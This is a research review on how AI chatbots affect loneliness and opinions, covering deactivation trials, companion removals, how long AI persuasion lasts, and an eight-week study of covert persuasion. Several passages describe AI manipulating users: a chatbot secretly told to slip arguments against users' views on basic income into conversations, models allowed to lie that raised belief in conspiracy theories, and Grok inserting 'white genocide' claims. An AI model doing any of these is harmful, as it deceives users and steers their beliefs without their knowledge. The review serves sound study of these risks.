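Ibrahim and colleagues argue that small effects on individuals can have serious consequences across hundreds of millions of users. Psychologists disagree about how readily to accept such arguments. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, hold that even a correlation of 0.05 can matter "in the not-very-long run". A *d* of 0.20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10. *Not all effects are indispensable* warns that the field now risks treating every small effect as important, and calls for reasoning that others can check.

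For satisfaction with social contact, part of that reasoning is arithmetic. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.95, and anyone below 4, the middle of the 7-point scale, counts as dissatisfied. About 3.7% of people would then be dissatisfied at the neutral group's average of 5.70, and about 5.6% at the sycophantic group's average of 5.51. That is 19 more people in every 1,000, which would be a lot across a large user base, even though the average person would hardly notice the change. Real ratings don't follow a perfect bell curve, so this is only an illustration.

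The calculation also assumes that users talk to a chatbot about their personal lives four times a week, as the participants did. The researchers had to remove the flattery from the neutral version, so it is not what most people would otherwise use. The difference between an ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic one is probably smaller than the difference in the trial.

Duration matters as much as the number of users. *Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (2026) discusses the common argument that small effects accumulate, but as its title indicates, effects may also shrink. Three weeks is too short to show which will happen here. Ibrahim and colleagues say the effects might intensify or level off over months of use.

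Five days is long enough to correct a first impression, but it would not ordinarily count as long use. The five-day trial included at most 100 minutes of conversation, and in the Replika trial, one difference between the groups took three weeks to disappear. The short duration especially limits what the trial can show about memory, because even on the last day the chatbot had only four earlier conversations to draw on. The four-week trial, which also found little effect of memory, has a similar limitation.

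## What changes when people stop using AI

Trials that assign people to use a chatbot measure the effect of adding one to their lives. They reveal little about how a chatbot habit affects someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years, because ten more minutes a day with a research chatbot will hardly change that person's routine. To study an existing habit, researchers can recruit regular users, pay a randomly chosen group to stop, and compare them with those who continue. This method will become more useful as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

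Stopping AI use doesn't simply reverse the effects of starting. Suppose a man used to take his spreadsheet problems to a colleague and now takes them to ChatGPT. If a trial takes ChatGPT away for two weeks, he may ask the colleague again, and the trial would record the extra contact. But if the colleague has since moved away, two weeks without AI won't bring the friendship back. The trial measures how continued use affects people who already have the habit, not how they would be living if they had never started.

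### Paying people to leave Facebook

The design comes from research on social media. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These people spent more time with family and friends, but also watching television alone. Their well-being improved, they knew less about the news, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment ended.

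Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues then ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), they offered one group $150 to stay off one of the two platforms for six weeks, and a control group $25 to stay off for only the first week.

Paying the control group to leave social media briefly means that everyone has joined a study about giving it up and has gone through the same deactivation process. This reduces demand effects and should make the two groups about equally likely to stay in the study, but it also means the researchers can measure only the effect of the five extra weeks.

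People who left Facebook for longer scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety. The improvement for Instagram was 0.041 SD, which was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes. App records showed that people spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. A removal trial therefore compares a product with whatever people do instead. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-randomized methods to their data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions.

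### Two weeks without an assistant

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied this design to AI. They recruited 625 ChatGPT users in the United States who had used it for at least a month, spent at least 15 minutes a day on it, and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 of them to abstain for 14 days and 319 to abstain for one day.

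A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI assistants. It also checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. It could not detect other assistants on a phone, so for those the researchers relied on participants' honesty. Among people who completed the survey at the end of the two weeks, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group had fully followed the rules.

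Few of these people used ChatGPT for company. About 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Any social effect would have to come mainly from practical use, such as asking ChatGPT for a recipe instead of phoning a parent.

The table compares how much each group changed from its starting level. A positive number means a larger increase in the two-week group.

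| Outcome during the fortnight | Difference (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 | 0.015 |
| Frequency of contact in person | 0.18 | 0.019 |
| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, from daily surveys | 0.15 | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | 0.13 | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | 0.576 |

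If the test for loneliness was two-sided, its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01 SD. The true effect could be nearly twice the estimate or close to zero. The estimate may also be too high, because small effects tend to reach significance only when chance exaggerates them. If the true effect were a reduction of 0.05 SD, a trial this precise would find a significant reduction about one time in five, and all of those significant estimates would be about 0.09 SD or more.

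According to the paper's abstract, time spent socialising rose significantly. The average difference over the fortnight was not significant, but the difference grew significantly, by 0.024 SD a day. At that rate it would widen by about 0.3 SD between the first day and the last, so a weekend trial would have missed most of the increase.

Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or general well-being, but they could easily have missed an effect as small as Facebook's. Two weeks after the trial, emotional state was an estimated 0.076 SD better in the two-week group (p = 0.294). The Facebook estimate was smaller and was significant only because that study had nearly 20,000 participants.

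Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI takes over small requests for help that would otherwise bring people together. At the end, the two-week group described in their own words how their social interactions had changed. They reported an improvement in 41.5% of the answers, little or no change in 42.3%, and a worse or mixed experience in 8.8%. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, which is probably a minimum because the question did not ask about it directly. Another 9.2% credited free time or fewer distractions from using their devices less, which might also have happened if they had given up some other app.

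### Years of use mattered more than minutes a day

Loneliness fell further in people with older ChatGPT accounts. If the researchers measured account age in SDs, as they did their outcomes, the reduction would be about 0.2 SD for someone whose account was one SD older than average and close to zero for someone whose account was one SD newer than average. How long people used AI each day made no difference.

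This fits the idea that a habit gradually changes whom people ask for help, and it is a reason to study established users as well as new ones. But people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later arrivals in age, work or personality, and the study didn't assign their start dates. The result for daily time is also limited, because participants estimated their own use and the study left out anyone below 15 minutes a day. It doesn't contradict the finding by Fang and colleagues that people who talked to ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier. Fang and colleagues compared heavier and lighter users, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested whether heavier users gained more from stopping.

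### Did giving up AI cause the change?

Participants knew which group they were in. People who have gone without AI for two weeks may feel that it should have done them some good, and having the control group give up AI for one day only partly controls for this expectation.

The follow-up survey gives some reason to doubt what participants reported about themselves. Among the 442 people who answered it two weeks after the trial, those who had abstained for longer said they were using AI less than the others (by 0.43 SD). Yet among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. The records cover only ChatGPT, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that use was the same. But if people exaggerated how far they had cut back, they may also have exaggerated how much less lonely they felt. However, participants who wanted to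 please the researchers would probably have reported better moods too, and those who abstained for longer did not.

In the same survey, the two-week group was 0.16 SD less lonely than the one-day group. The difference was larger than during the trial, but the margins of error are too wide to show that the effect grew. If people had gone back to their usual AI use, a lasting difference would need another cause, such as friendships they had revived during the two weeks.

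Attrition is a more serious problem. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the two-week group completed the survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Money probably explains the gap, since the two-week group could earn an $80 bonus for abstaining and the one-day group only $5.71. By the follow-up, completion had fallen to 76% and 66%.

If the two-week group had lost people at the same rate as the other group, about 36 fewer of its members would have finished. If those 36 were its least lonely finishers, leaving them out would raise the group's average loneliness by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, assuming loneliness scores follow a bell curve. That increase would more than cancel the reported effect.

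That is an extreme case. The main analysis also included the surveys that people completed before dropping out, and it adjusted for starting scores. Zhao and colleagues had originally planned to compare only the start and end of the fortnight. They got similar estimates when they did this and gave more weight to finishers who resembled the people who had dropped out. This weighting corrects only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, so it would miss, for example, a new relationship that left someone too busy for surveys.

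Abstaining may also have effects of its own. At the follow-up, the two-week group felt more competent and more in control of their choices, by 0.18 SD each, perhaps because getting through two weeks without a familiar tool is an achievement. People may also have freed up time by postponing work. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports on diaries that ten heavy users in South Korea kept during four working days without AI. Some turned to other people and found them more helpful than a chatbot, although asking felt like an imposition. Others put tasks off until the study was over. Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in hours worked, but they did not measure how much people got done.

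The people most attached to AI may have refused to take part. Of 7,900 people who answered the screening questions, 1,250 met all the conditions, including willingness to stop using AI for $40 a week. Each participant also stopped while most of the people around them presumably kept using it. If a whole office lost its AI assistants at once, colleagues might help one another more, or they might all be too busy to help.

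A grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. Zhao and colleagues say that they chose to study ChatGPT before receiving the money and that OpenAI had no part in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

### When a company takes a companion away

Companies sometimes remove an AI from people who never agreed to give it up. Researchers can treat the removal as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes some people's circumstances at a known time. This lets them study people who would never join a paid trial, but because no one was randomly assigned to lose the AI, they need another basis for comparison.

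In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed erotic roleplay for users worldwide. Chatbots that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". In March the company let existing users go back to the old version.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the app update. It had fallen by 1 point in the same weeks of 2022, and it fell by 4 points after another Replika update in June 2023. Neither the season nor a general dislike of updates therefore explains the rise. The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad and found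 that 60 linked the sadness to changes in Replika.

Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%). The forums were also four times as busy, so the number of these posts per day rose about twentyfold. Neither figure is a rate per user. The rise could have come from members feeling worse or from different people posting, and users who never post don't appear in the data. De Freitas and colleagues accept that this part of their research can't establish cause. The timing and content of the posts leave little doubt that the change upset the people who wrote them, but they don't show how many other users felt the same or how long the distress lasted.

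OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, restored it after protests, and retired it on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who mourned the first removal, including one who regretted not being able to say goodbye. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. Both papers are good sources on why people wanted the model back, but few people who were indifferent or relieved would have posted under that hashtag.

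*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied a Reddit community for people with romantic AI companions, surveying 43 people and interviewing 13. Participants found changes by AI companies more disruptive than the opinions of friends or the public. Some tried to recover their companions by writing new instructions or moving them to another company's chatbot. Losing GPT-4o therefore rarely meant giving up AI, so reactions to its removal can't be compared with the results of a trial in which people went without any assistant. Grief is also weak evidence of whether the relationship had been good for someone because, like the separation distress in the four-week trial, it could follow the loss of something harmful or helpful.

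*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. It uses an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before each disruption and measures how far the actual figures depart from it. The study adjusts this projection using Reddit communities unconnected with the platforms. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after the disruptions. Several kinds of distress rose more when the disruption cut off more of the relationship.

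However, when a change left the companion available, Do and colleagues included it only if news coverage or an official statement had documented it and users were known to have reacted badly. This was meant to exclude trivial updates, but it also excludes significant changes that users accepted calmly. The average therefore covers only disruptions that people complained about, and will overstate the response to a typical one. The comparison between severe and mild disruptions is less vulnerable to this problem, but it is based on only 30 events.

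### Outages and Italy's ban

For researchers, one advantage of an outage over a product update is that its timing has nothing to do with how people use the product. But when a failure at Cloudflare, a company that many websites rely on, cut off ChatGPT in November 2025, it also cut off other services, so the effect of losing AI is hard to separate from the effect of losing the rest. An outage of a few hours is also too short to affect loneliness, though it could show whether people ask colleagues for help when the chatbot is down. Oh and colleagues cite the Cloudflare failure as a reason for their diary study, but they studied a planned break from AI.

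National bans last longer and affect people whether or not they want to stop using AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023, and economists compared programmers there with programmers elsewhere. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity immediately fell by 8.7%. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of programmers' output, although the effect differed between more and less experienced programmers. The two studies measured output differently, and neither measured effects on social life.

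Many people also got around the ban. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) attributes a brief drop in output to users looking for ways to reach ChatGPT and then finding them. Such evasion dilutes a comparison between countries, just as participants who ignore their instructions dilute an intent-to-treat effect. Any effect on loneliness would look smaller still across the whole population, because most Italians did not use ChatGPT. Detecting it would require a large loneliness survey that was already running in Italy and in a similar country when the ban began. Even with such a survey, ChatGPT had been public for only about four months, so users had not had time to form the years-long habits that seemed to matter in the trial by Zhao and colleagues.

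## How much persuasion is left after months

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure people's attitudes minutes after a single conversation. A few have measured the same people again later, with results ranging from no detectable fading after two months to a loss of about 86% of the effect after ten months.

### Measuring the same people again

In a re-contact study, participants rate a statement before talking to the AI, immediately afterwards, and again after a delay. A control group talks about something unrelated and answers at the same times, because opinions also change with the news.

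Suppose average support for a new railway starts at 50 out of 100 in both groups. After the conversation it is 62 in the AI group and 52 in the control group, and three months later it is 55 and 53. The effect has fallen from 10 points to 2, so retention is 20%. A researcher without a control group would see a rise of 12 points shrink to 5 and report retention of 42%.

The lasting effect can be small even when a high percentage of the initial shift remains. For example, if half of a two-point shift remains, the lasting effect is one point, which is smaller than the nearly two points left when 14% of a 13-point shift remains.

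### Two weeks: moral judgements and humility

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their rating, and four with a neutral one. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

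The effect lasted over the next two weeks but did not grow, although it did grow according to the abstract. Among the 47 people who returned, ratings of the acts that the chatbot had excused fell from 7.48 to 6.98 immediately and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios also fell, by 0.20 points over the whole period. After subtracting the change in the control scenarios, the shift is 0.47 points both times.

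The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The control scenarios are a weak check on this, because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. The chatbot's smaller effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer had disappeared by the follow-up.

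*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect faded more. In the study, 124 people discussed 20 moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from fixed moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. Straight afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD in their leaning towards rules and by 0.98 SD in their leaning towards consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73 SD, about 59% and 74% of the original.

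Lyu and colleagues describe the shift towards consequences as stable because its decline was not statistically significant, while the decline in the shift towards rules was. This doesn't establish that the shift towards rules fades faster, because that would require a direct test of the difference between the two declines.

The largest of the two-week studies had 400 participants and concerned intellectual humility, the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026), a chatbot explained the idea, questioned people about it and asked them to invent situations in which it would help. Their humility scores rose 0.19 points more than the control group's on a seven-point scale, and the difference was the same 14 days later.

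Mahjabin and Baten put retention at 102%, but the margin of error around the change was about 0.09 points, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half without the study detecting it. The participants had also just learned how a humble person thinks, which may have taught them how to answer a questionnaire about humility.

### One month and two months

Changes in policy opinions faded faster. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. The AI argued for a set position in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

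A month later, the researchers re-contacted participants from the first of their three experiments. Among people who had talked to GPT-4o and answered both surveys, 36% of the effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then rebutted that evidence over three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points more on a 0-to-100 scale than it did in a control group.

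Costello and colleagues surveyed the participants in that experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change from their answers right after the conversation. The 95% confidence interval for the change over two months was about 2.3 points either way, so a loss of more than a seventh of the effect is unlikely.

These figures predate a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reported that the authors had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The authors reported that a corrected analysis gave results of similar size. In September 2026 they posted a new version of their dataset, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, which cuts the main sample from 2,190 people to 2,044.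 Its summary still describes a reduction in conspiracy beliefs of about 20% that remained two months later.

### Ten months: AI against expert persuaders

The longest follow-up comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In three of them, participants discussed one of ten UK policy issues by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

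The table gives each group's immediate effect compared with the control group, in points on a 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best tenth or so from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

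The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Even so, none of the 275 people the researchers assessed individually had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

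AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation with whether participants felt their partner had lied.

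Hölbling and colleagues' meta-analysis found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but it only covered studies found in searches up to May 2025. The models in those studies ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and most of the comparisons used a single message, which gives an AI less opportunity to present many facts.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. For the policy experiments, 2,782 people answered again, a median of ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

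The AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders about 5%, but this is poor evidence that persuasion by AI lasts longer. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining human effect runs from −1.1 to 1.9 points. If the human persuaders had also kept 14%, about one point would have remained, which is well inside that interval. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4) may exist only because it moved people further initially.

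A remaining effect of 1.9 points is small, but it is hard to explain as a demand effect. Someone who agreed with the AI to please the researchers would have little reason to keep doing so ten months later.

Effects on behaviour may fade completely. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, they received another £1 and chose again, with no new conversation. Neither effect was still detectable. The AI's lead over the fundraisers dropped from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence, so at most about a third of it probably remained.

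### Why the figures do not form one curve

| What the conversation changed | Delay | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Moral ratings, towards leniency | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Leaning towards moral rules | 2 weeks | About 59% |
| Leaning towards consequences | 2 weeks | About 74% |
| Intellectual humility | 2 weeks | About 100% |
| Policy opinions | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
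| Policy opinions | 10 months (median) | 14% |

Even the two results for policy opinions don't fit a simple pattern of decay. Suppose the same share of an effect survives each month, and take 39%, the midpoint of the one-month results. The share left after ten months would be

0.39¹⁰ ≈ 0.00008

If the persuasive effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate, less than 0.01% of it would have been left after ten months, but 14% remained. For a constant rate to leave 14% after ten months, 82% of the effect would have to remain from each month to the next, which is twice the share that was left after the first month.

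One explanation is that fading slows down. Perhaps 14% of the change is lasting, and 29% of the rest survives each month. That would leave 39% after one month and 14% after ten, as observed. But this model has two adjustable numbers and only two results to match, so the good fit is not evidence that it is right.

The experiments also differed in ways that could explain the gap. The one-month result comes from a single 2024 model, GPT-4o, which used a range of rhetorical strategies. The ten-month result combines six mostly newer models, all instructed to supply plenty of information, on issues that the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. It also combines different delays, since the follow-up to the experiment with fundraisers came after about five months. To measure how the effect changes over time, researchers could give everyone the same kind of conversation and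 randomly assign each person to a follow-up after one, three or ten months.

### Who comes back

Attrition can inflate estimates of how much persuasion lasts, because the people who answer a second survey may be the ones who remember the first conversation best. Suppose an AI moves 100 people by 10 points each. Months later, the 50 who follow politics have kept 4 points each and the other 50 have kept nothing, so the true average is 2 points, or 20% retention. If 40 of those who follow politics answer the second survey but only 20 of the others do, the average among respondents is 2.7 points, and retention appears to be 27%.

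Reweighting can correct this if the researchers recorded interest in politics at the start. Among the people who returned, they count each interested person as 1.25 people (50/40) and each of the others as 2.5 (50/20). The average is then the correct 2 points. The method fails if the people who returned differ from those who didn't in some way that nobody recorded, such as having enjoyed the conversation.

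Bounds require fewer assumptions but give a range instead of a single answer. If 70% of one group returns and 60% of the other, researchers can remove the extra people from the first group and calculate the effect twice, once without its highest scorers and once without its lowest. The effect should lie between the two results for people who would have returned whichever group they were in.

In the ten-month follow-up, 69% of the people from the policy experiments returned, at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. The AI's lead over human persuaders remained under both reweighting and bounding analyses. The 1.9-point effect also depends on who returned from the control group, and the lower limit of its confidence interval is only 0.4 points.

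Costello and colleagues used a simpler check. They assumed that the 14% of participants who missed the follow-up had returned to their original belief, which gave an estimated effect of 12.7 points, about three quarters of the immediate one. Under the same assumption, the ten-month effect would be about 1.3 points, or roughly 10% retention. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the ten-month follow-up, so they could choose how to analyse it after seeing the data.

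### Why some beliefs last longer

A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim, and a good rebuttal removes a reason for believing it. Someone who learns why a photograph of the Moon landing looks odd can't easily unlearn the explanation. Opinions on taxes or housing depend on values and priorities as well as facts, and people keep hearing arguments from both sides. Participants in the conspiracy study also chose a belief they held and gave their own reasons for it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the issues. These differences could explain the results, but no one has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of conversation.

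Psychologists have found that attitudes last longer when people have weighed the arguments carefully. Mahjabin and Baten's participants had to produce their own examples, which may be why the change lasted. By this reasoning, the effect of an AI's long, rapid messages should fade faster, because readers have little time to question them. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for faster fading and did not find it, although their estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

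A lasting change in belief can be for the worse. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with AI models about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that the researchers allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. A later correction reversed the increase, so even a durable change in belief may last only until someone argues well against it.

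The tests may also make changes look more durable than they are. In the two studies of moral judgement, people rated the same scenarios or dilemmas they had discussed. Some may have remembered their earlier answers and repeated them to be consistent, though this is harder to do after ten months.

### What repeated conversations add

With these retention figures, the total effect of weekly conversations that each move someone by one point could depend heavily on whether part of each shift is permanent. If 39% of a shift survives each month, about 81% survives each week, and the total levels off at about five points. If 14% of each shift is permanent and the rest fades at that rate, the total reaches about 11 points after a year and is still rising. Both totals are probably too high, because people who have heard the main arguments are harder to move again, and weekly conversations of this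 kind may be rare in ordinary use.

*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) covers 770 Italian adults who each had four weekly conversations with the same AI model on the same topic: climate change, anxiety about mathematics, or health misinformation. After each conversation, people rated how much it had changed their opinion and how firmly they still held their original view. They also said how they would split an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity.

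These data can show whether people report less change after the fourth conversation than after the first, but not how much of each change survived the week, because Carrillo and colleagues didn't ask for people's opinions both just before and just after each new conversation. The study also had no control group that discussed something else. The models had instructions to point out fallacies and stay on the topic rather than to argue for a particular position. Selective attrition is also a serious concern, because the dataset includes only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. Those who completed four long debates with a chatbot probably enjoyed arguing with it more than most people would.

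In *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, 2026), 576 Americans either talked to one of several AI characters about sustainable shopping or had no conversation. Straight afterwards, people who had talked to any of the four animated characters chose more sustainable products in a simulated shop than the group without a conversation. About two months later, only those who had talked to the beluga whale still did so by a statistically significant margin. Talking to the whale had also made people's environmental attitudes greener at first, but that difference was no longer significant by then.

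Only half of the participants returned for the follow-up, and the researchers had offered a second session with the same character before then. A software fault lost many records of that session, so the follow-up result combines any remaining effect of the first conversation with any effect of the second. Separating the two would require a trial that randomly assigns participants to one conversation or several, with a final survey months after the last one.

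## Eight weeks of hidden persuasion in an ordinary chatbot

Most persuasion experiments put participants in a conversation they might never have in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how far a chatbot can shift opinions when it argues only if a conversation happens to touch on a related subject.

They were partly responding to an incident in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball. Those claims were easy to spot, but a company could change its chatbot's instructions to make its replies favour certain arguments more subtly.

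Single-conversation experiments could understate this danger because participants talk only once with an unfamiliar chatbot. The chatbot on someone's phone may have a lot of information about them and could repeat a message for months.

### A chatbot service built for the experiment

Velez and colleagues built their own service, with web search, file uploads, voice conversations and a phone app. Users could choose between two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. People who already used AI could ask their usual chatbot to summarize their preferences, then upload the summary to the new service.

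For the first four weeks nobody received arguments about the main topic. The researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks on the service, such as planning a trip or checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the service rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. On 4 August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- Hidden persuasion (1,422 people): for eight weeks, the chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against the user's existing opinion of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone whether or not they work.
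- Unmodified chatbot (1,106 people): the same service without the instruction.
- Open persuasion (632 people): the unmodified chatbot for eight weeks, followed by one conversation about basic income with a chatbot inside the final survey, which argued against the user's opinion throughout.

To make the groups comparable, the researchers sorted people into 158 sets of 20 with similar opinions on basic income, trust in the service and habits of use. Within each set, they randomly assigned nine people to hidden persuasion, seven to the unmodified chatbot and four to open persuasion. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. In each group, 81% answered the final survey, so selective attrition is a minor concern.

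Building their own service let the researchers control the chatbot's instructions and record every message without persuading an AI company to take part. It was also expensive. At the published rates, payments to participants from August onwards could have come to about $160,000, not including the cost of running the models. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, paid for the research with a grant.

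The drawback is that participants had not chosen this chatbot themselves. Some may have had ten quick conversations a week just to get paid, and taken their private or political questions to the chatbot they normally used. The topics they raised on the service may therefore differ from those in people's ordinary use.

### The secret instruction

Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no firm opinion about it, which should make persuasion easier. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the policy. OpenResearch, a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Basic income is also relevant to many everyday subjects, such as jobs and household budgets.

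The model's instruction was to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare and, when one came up, to mention basic income in passing and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. If there was no natural opening, the model was to say nothing about basic income. Suppose a woman who supports basic income asks for help with her budget after her employer cuts her hours. The chatbot would help with the budget, then might add that some people propose a basic income but that it would be costly and could discourage work. A second AI model checked these additions, and the service deleted a closing paragraph if the addition in it seemed forced.

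The researchers developed the wording by replaying the opening messages of participants' earlier conversations. In a final test on 100 such messages, the chatbot raised basic income in 30% of conversations when arguing for it and 23% when arguing against it. In actual use, it raised the topic in about 3.4% of conversations. The earlier conversations included paid tasks on economic data and political claims, which may be why the test rates were so much higher.

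Five weeks into the treatment, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had come across the topic, though the researchers had expected nearly everyone to. In September they added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic subjects for users to discuss. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had come across the topic at least once. Without the changes, reaching that share would have taken about 11 more weeks.

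### Ten times the effect from one conversation

In the final survey, participants answered the same three questions about basic income before and after a conversation with the survey's chatbot. Those outside the open-persuasion group talked to it about their impressions of autumn. The researchers used the answers from before the conversation to measure the effect of hidden persuasion, and the answers from after it to measure the effect of open persuasion.

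| | Hidden persuasion, eight weeks | Open persuasion, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Hidden persuasion had a significant effect only by a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which the researchers had registered in advance. A two-sided test would put it at the usual threshold of 0.05. The margin of error for the one-point shift in support for a monthly payment runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, which includes zero. None of the seven weekly surveys, which asked a single question about basic income, showed an effect. The true effect could be zero or twice the estimate, but either would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

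The models were capable of persuading people. In a test before the trial, some of the 1,000 people recruited online had a single conversation designed to change their opinion of basic income. DeepSeek V3.2 shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

### Reach multiplied by strength

The average effect on everyone assigned to hidden persuasion is the product of two quantities:

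average effect = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

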